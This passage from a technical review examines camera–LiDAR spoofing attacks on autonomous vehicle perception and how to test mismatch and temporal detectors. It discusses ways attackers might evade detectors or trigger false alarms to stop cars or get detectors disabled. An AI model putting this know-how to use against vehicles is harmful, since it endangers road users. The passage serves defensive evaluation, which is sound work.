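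In another respect, the simulation may make detection too easy. It added false points to the scan without removing the real points behind them, and a LiDAR-only check such as CARLO might detect that inconsistency. A real spoofing signal could replace the true echoes and avoid the inconsistency.

Each test also covered only a single moment. The results don't show whether the two false signals could stay aligned while the car approaches, or whether the car would brake.

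### Whether the image made any difference

The 85.5% figure may not measure an attack on fusion, because the perception network was PointPillars, which in its standard form detects objects from LiDAR points alone. Khan and colleagues' survey, which has the same first author, lists PointPillars under single-sensor perception and describes such systems as using only laser data.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* describes a version that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes them, but doesn't name the network that computes those features or explain how PointPillars was adapted to use them. One figure shows a false pedestrian detected after LiDAR points were added, next to an unmodified camera image. The caption presents this as validation of the LiDAR half of the attack.

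If the network did not use the image, the experiment shows only that PointPillars can detect a realistic cluster of points. Even if the network used the image, the points alone might have been enough, since Hallyburton and colleagues found that fusion can depend heavily on LiDAR. The paper reports no test with only the points or only the picture. A few such runs in the same scenes would show whether the attack needs both.

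| Image | LiDAR scan | What it means if the network reports the phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The network makes this mistake without an attack |
| Unchanged | False points | The LiDAR attack is enough |
| False figure | Unchanged | The camera attack is enough |
| False figure | False points, aligned | The combined attack works |
| False figure | False points, out of line | The network doesn't need the two to match |

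*Cross-Modal Phantom* reports results only for the aligned combination. If false points alone succeeded just as often, the attack would not need a second device to fool this network. The false figure could still help evade a mismatch detector, but showing that would require recording the detector's alarms in every run.

The survey's own demonstration has the same weakness. It inserted one pedestrian into one scene and again used PointPillars, which gave the false pedestrian a score of 0.74 and a real car 0.43.

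### The dispute over synchronization

Earlier researchers doubted that combining separate attacks would be practical. Cao and colleagues considered using stickers against the camera and a laser against the LiDAR before they chose a single printed object. They argued that separate attacks would cost more, be easier to notice and need precise synchronization. Zhu and colleagues considered combining stickers, several drones and a radar transmitter against three sensors. They called finding the right moment and keeping the attacks synchronized for long enough "almost mission impossible".

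Both teams made these arguments to explain why they used a single type of object, and neither tested a combined attack. *Cross-Modal Phantom* doesn't refute the arguments, because its script perfectly synchronized the two false signals by putting them into the same frame, and aligned them with KITTI's own calibration data.

Part of the dispute comes from mixing up two timescales. To place false points accurately, a spoofer has to time its pulses to within nanoseconds of the LiDAR's. The light and the LiDAR signal only have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other. The sub-nanosecond requirement that Zhu and colleagues mention applies to radar transmitters, so it is not an argument against a camera–LiDAR pair.

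Keeping both devices aimed at a moving car and effective for a second or more is therefore probably harder than synchronizing them, and the earlier doubts about doing so still stand. Khan and colleagues say coordinated attacks are difficult to study because they require expensive hardware, advanced simulators or access to commercial vehicles.

### No hardware demonstration yet

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two real devices made a camera and a LiDAR report the same false object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list joint camera–LiDAR attacks among 12 underexplored threats, but their three proof-of-concept experiments test others. They also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been evaluated with sensor fusion.

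Each half of the attack has its own difficulties. Khan and colleagues note that filters in automotive cameras block most light above about 700 nanometres, so an infrared projector would need far more power. Too much power can saturate the camera's pixels and make the false figure less convincing. Sunlight and distance also weaken the projected pattern.

The defences in newer LiDAR sensors would largely prevent the attacker from injecting a chosen pattern of points. They are less effective against hiding attacks, and Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes a method that concealed five real cars from newer LiDARs.

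For a car with a newer LiDAR, a two-device hiding attack may therefore be the more realistic threat. One device would hide a real vehicle from the LiDAR while the other kept the camera network from recognizing it. The attacker would not have to create matching shapes, only make each sensor's software miss the vehicle. A check that compares detected objects would then find no unpaired box. But if the camera attack fooled only the object detector, stereo depth would still show a solid surface where the LiDAR had lost its points. A mismatch detector could use that difference if it treats missing LiDAR data as evidence.

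## Turn attack results into a claim about the detector

A detector is robust to physical attackers only if no attack they can carry out evades it. One successful attack shows that it isn't robust. Failed attacks are evidence of robustness only under the conditions tested, so a careful claim has to include those conditions.

### What a test report should contain

- The physical channels that the testers used. A detector that withstands paint may still miss LiDAR spoofing or an altered shape.
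- An attack optimized against the detector itself, using only what each channel can produce.
- A false positive rate that the testers set on clean recordings before running any attack. A high AUC is not enough, because a detector such as AION can have one and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate.
- Recordings from a real camera and a real LiDAR that observe the attack at the same time.
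- Results for whole approaches, from the distance at which the car could first detect the object to the distance at which it can no longer stop.
- The car's response, including its response to false alarms.

A claim that met these conditions might be that the car stopped in time in all 59 approaches at 30 km/h, against printed patches up to 1 metre wide whose designers knew the detector, with one false alarm per ten hours of clean driving. Even this result would show only, with 95% confidence, that such patches succeed in fewer than about 5% of approaches. The 59 approaches would also have to differ as much as real ones do, so driving past the same patch 59 times on one afternoon would not be enough.

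An attack has to fool perception and also avoid an alarm, so the report should count how often attacks do both. Suppose a strong patch hides a car in 90% of approaches, and the detector misses 10% of those. A weaker patch hides the car in only 40% of approaches, but the detector misses 60% of those. The weaker patch succeeds in 24% of all approaches and the stronger one in 9%, so testing only the stronger patch would make the detector look better than it is.

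### False alarms per hour

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A false positive rate of 5%, respectable in many research papers, would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Limiting these to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

The software can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. Let $N$ be the number of frames per hour, $p$ the false positive rate and $r$ the chance that an alarm in one frame continues into the next. The number of separate alarms per hour that last at least $k$ frames is

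$$N\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{k-1}.$$

If frames are independent, an alarm in one frame doesn't change the chance of an alarm in the next, so $r$ equals $p$. The table compares this case with one in which an alarm continues into the next frame 80% of the time and lasts half a second on average.

| Alarms required in a row | Per hour, independent frames | Per hour, alarms continue 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
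| 1 | 1,710 | 360 |
| 2 | 86 | 288 |
| 3 | 4 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 147 |
| 10 | Practically none | 48 |

The first row is below 1,800 because some alarms cover more than one frame.

Waiting for five alarms would leave about one false reaction in four days of nonstop driving if frames were independent, but 147 an hour if alarms persist. Persistent alarms are more realistic, because the usual causes of false alarms, such as headlight glare, a wet road or slightly wrong calibration, last much longer than a tenth of a second. The 80% is only an illustration, and testers can measure the real value by recording when each alarm starts and stops.

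They also need far more clean driving than the usual datasets contain. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, or 50 minutes in total. A detector that raised no alarms in that time could still have a true rate of up to 3.6 alarms an hour.

### One approach instead of one frame

A car approaching an object at 30 km/h takes 3.4 seconds to go from 35 metres away to 7 metres away, which gives the detector about 34 frames. If an attack evades the detector in 95% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of evading it in all 34 is $0.95^{34}$, or about 17%.

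The attack gets through an approach without an alarm much more often when its failures persist from one frame to the next. If an alarm continues into the next frame 80% of the time, the attack gets through 67% of approaches without an alarm, although it still evades the detector in 95% of frames. If the detector always catches the attack in either every frame of an approach or none, the attack gets through 95% of approaches.

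| Reaction requires | Approaches with no reaction, independent frames | Approaches with no reaction, alarms continue 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 17% | 67% |
| Three alarms in a row | 99.6% | 79% |

The 17% is reassuring only if the detector raises fewer alarms in clean driving. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would also raise an alarm in 5% of clean frames, and so in 83% of clean drives of the same length. It could not tell this attack from normal traffic. Whole-approach detection rates should therefore be compared with alarm rates over equally long stretches of clean driving.

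Waiting for alarms in a row has another weakness, because an attack may not need consecutive frames. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) blurred the camera images in a driving simulator at only every eleventh time step, about twice a second. One driving system's score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 100 to 36. Even a detector that caught every blurred image would never raise three alarms in a row. This result comes from one route, and some of the study's other results vary erratically, but testers should include intermittent attacks.

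An attack's success rate can also rise over consecutive frames. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated LiDAR spoofing in recorded Waymo drives, alternating 32 attacked frames with 32 clean ones. One of the networks tested combined the latest four scans. Removing the points from a 40° section hid the target vehicle from this network in about 47% of cases in the first attacked frame, and in about 90% once all four scans were affected. The rate dropped to about 15% in the first clean frame. A test that attacked only single frames would have measured about half of the success rate that the sustained attack reached.

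### From missed detections to what the car does

Even a high success rate per frame may not change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs from earlier attacks and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated driving system. The best attack hid the sign in 71% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in the tests.

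Much of the 71% was due to distance. The same network never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distance bands, it missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The tracker also protected the car. Apollo starts tracking an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and drops it after six consecutive misses. The signs became easier to detect as the car approached, so Apollo was tracking them before the car reached its braking distance.

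Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances between the point where the network first detects a normal sign and the point where the car can no longer stop. Against the YOLOv5 network, average success per frame rose only from 41% to 62%, but between 20 and 25 metres it rose from 12% to 93%. At 56 km/h, the car ran the sign in all ten simulated runs, compared with none before the redesign.

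The simulation dropped detections at random within each 5-metre band, which again assumes independent frames. Longer runs of misses would make the tracker more likely to lose the sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between the two kinds of result as a reason to test complete driving systems on real hardware.

A test that runs a mismatch detector with the tracker should also include the braking software. If a false car needs four frames to enter Apollo's tracker, the detector has 0.4 seconds to react before it does. If the attack hides a real obstacle from the start, the system may have no track to fall back on, as in the simulated MSF-ADV collisions.

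### Results that prove less than they seem to

Perfect scores against attackers who don't know about the detector are weak evidence of robustness. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of three kinds of attack. But it had trained on the same three kinds, and none of the attackers tried to evade it. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, but that argument doesn't apply to their third attack, which edits the images digitally.

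Even with no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.17%, which is about 60 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

The opposite mistake is to treat a digital break as proof of a threat on the road. In their April 2026 review, Khan and colleagues call the coordinated camera–LiDAR attack they simulated a "practical and significant threat". They later say that they do not claim physical feasibility, and that the experiment shows what would happen if an attacker could produce those sensor data. The experiment supports only the later statement. A digital break of a mismatch detector shows that its comparison fails to flag some manipulated sensor data. Physical testing is then needed to determine whether an attacker can produce such data through any physical channel.

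Their review also shows that there is little physical evidence. Of the 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, only seven attack sensor fusion. Three of those affect both camera and LiDAR data: the attacks with the printed cone, the rooftop shapes and the foil-covered boards. By the review's count, only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests, and the other 33 relied on datasets or simulation. The count is rough, because the review's table lists weather or lighting conditions for more than 15 studies. Sixteen studies propose sensor fusion as a defence but, according to Khan and colleagues, provide no evidence that it would stop the attacks in question.

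Researchers can also mistake fooling a fusion network for evading a detector. The patches designed by Cheng and colleagues hid vehicles from fusion, but no mismatch detector was running, so their success rates don't show whether one would have raised an alarm. The results for the only fusion network in the ATLAS tests have the same limitation. That network reported a false parked car in 20% to 37% of attacked frames, depending on the number of injected points, compared with 16% to 32% for the simplest LiDAR-only network. The camera images showed no such car, and although the fusion network made poor use of that conflict, a mismatch detector might have flagged it.

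*Unity is Strength?* (2024) is a benchmark for this kind of comparison. It applies five types of LiDAR attack and six types of camera attack, modelled on physical attacks on the sensors, to seven fusion networks and five single-sensor networks. Including the single-sensor networks lets testers measure whether fusion helps and which designs help most. The benchmark measures object detection, so to use it for a mismatch detector, testers would have to run the detector on the same altered data, record its alarms and add attacks that try to avoid them. ATLAS would also suit this purpose, because each of its attacks comes with an equally long clean stretch from the same drive.

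### What checks over time add

A temporal check compares a sensor's current data with data it recorded shortly before, so it can detect a false object even if the object appears in both the camera and LiDAR data.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a check called 3D-TC2. A network uses earlier LiDAR scans to predict what will occupy each cell of a map around the car. The check flags a newly detected box if the network predicted something else, usually background, for most of the cells inside it. In nuScenes scenes with one false object about 8 metres ahead, the check caught 98% of the false cars that the object detector reported, but only 47% to 57% of the false pedestrians, depending on the detector. It ran at 41 frames a second, fast enough for a car.

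Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, retested 3D-TC2 and measured a false positive rate of 16% to 21%. Their own method avoids boxes because object detectors often place them badly around small objects. It works in these steps:

1. Estimate how each LiDAR point has moved, and use this to shift the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now.
2. Add the new scan and group nearby points into clusters.
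3. Discard every cluster that contains old points, since something was already there.
4. Raise an alarm if enough new points remain.

The results depended on how many points the attacker injected.

| Attack | False positive rate | False cars caught | False pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, up to 200 points | 4.5% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Sparse, up to 64 points | 9.3% | 85.4% | Not tested |

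ADoPT used different clustering settings for the two attacks. Nobody can know in advance which attack a car will face, so the car might have to run both settings, with false alarms from each. Even a 4.5% false alarm rate produces 1,620 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second.

ADoPT's decision time is a bigger problem. It takes 2.1 seconds to reach a decision, and a car at 30 km/h travels 17.5 metres in that time. Braking at 3.4 m/s², one of the rates in the stop-sign tests, requires another 10 metres. If an object first becomes visible at 35 metres, only about the first nine frames could produce an alarm in time for the car to stop. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the original accuracy.

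Both studies tested attacks that last a single frame. If an attack continues, its earlier false points become part of the history and may make the false object look established. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately to keep the history clean, but with a delay of 2.1 seconds, about 20 more scans would arrive before the first deletion. A false car that starts next to a real one and then moves away smoothly might also go undetected, because ADoPT tends to group adjacent points into one object. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless while the two are together, because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway.

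Temporal checks add little against a single-object attack. You and your colleagues expect 3D-TC2 to detect a hiding attack when it makes an object vanish abruptly, but to fail when an altered object stays in place as the car approaches. The printed cone is such an object, and because it is a real obstacle, it moves relative to the car exactly as one should.

### Which sensor to trust after an alarm

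Once the alarm goes off, the software has to decide what to do about an obstacle that only one sensor reports. Believing the report protects against an attack that hides a real obstacle from the other sensor, but it also makes the car brake for false obstacles. You et al. recommend putting collision avoidance first when their check may be wrong, which is reasonable at low speed with nobody close behind.

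Switching off the suspect sensor is riskier, since the software might switch off the one that still works. Even if it chooses correctly, the fusion network may not work with only the remaining sensor. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* found that the fusion methods of 2023 could fail when the LiDAR malfunctioned. A car meant to keep driving on one sensor therefore needs a separate network, and testers should measure how well the car drives with each sensor missing.

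Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a backup controller with actions planned in advance, such as parking, but leave this to future work. They simulated two driving systems, and attacks generally did less harm to the one with an extra safety controller. But even with no attack, that system completed only 74% of its route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops.

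### Alarms that an attacker causes on purpose

If an alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop the car by triggering the detector. This is much easier than evading the detector because the attacker doesn't have to make the two sensors agree. The most reliable way to trigger a mismatch detector is with the one-sensor attacks it catches best. Flooding the LiDAR with laser pulses, shining a light into the camera or hanging up infrared-absorbing fabric could each be enough.

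Attackers can already trigger braking in some cars that have no mismatch detector. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 false LiDAR points arranged as a wall caused emergency braking. If a detector stopped the car after any large mismatch, the attacker would not need to imitate a wall, and might be able to stop the car with a cruder device or from further away.

A graded response would reduce the attacker's effect on the car. The car could slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the mismatch continued and lay in its path. Braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 4.5 metres from 20 km/h, so even a small loss of speed makes a missed obstacle much less dangerous. Testers can measure the remaining weakness by applying each disturbance for increasingly long periods and recording how much speed the car loses, where it stops and how soon it recovers.

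They should also record what the operator does after repeated alarms. If the usual reaction is to raise the threshold or switch the detector off, an attacker could cause harmless alarms for a few days and then carry out an attack that the original settings would have caught.
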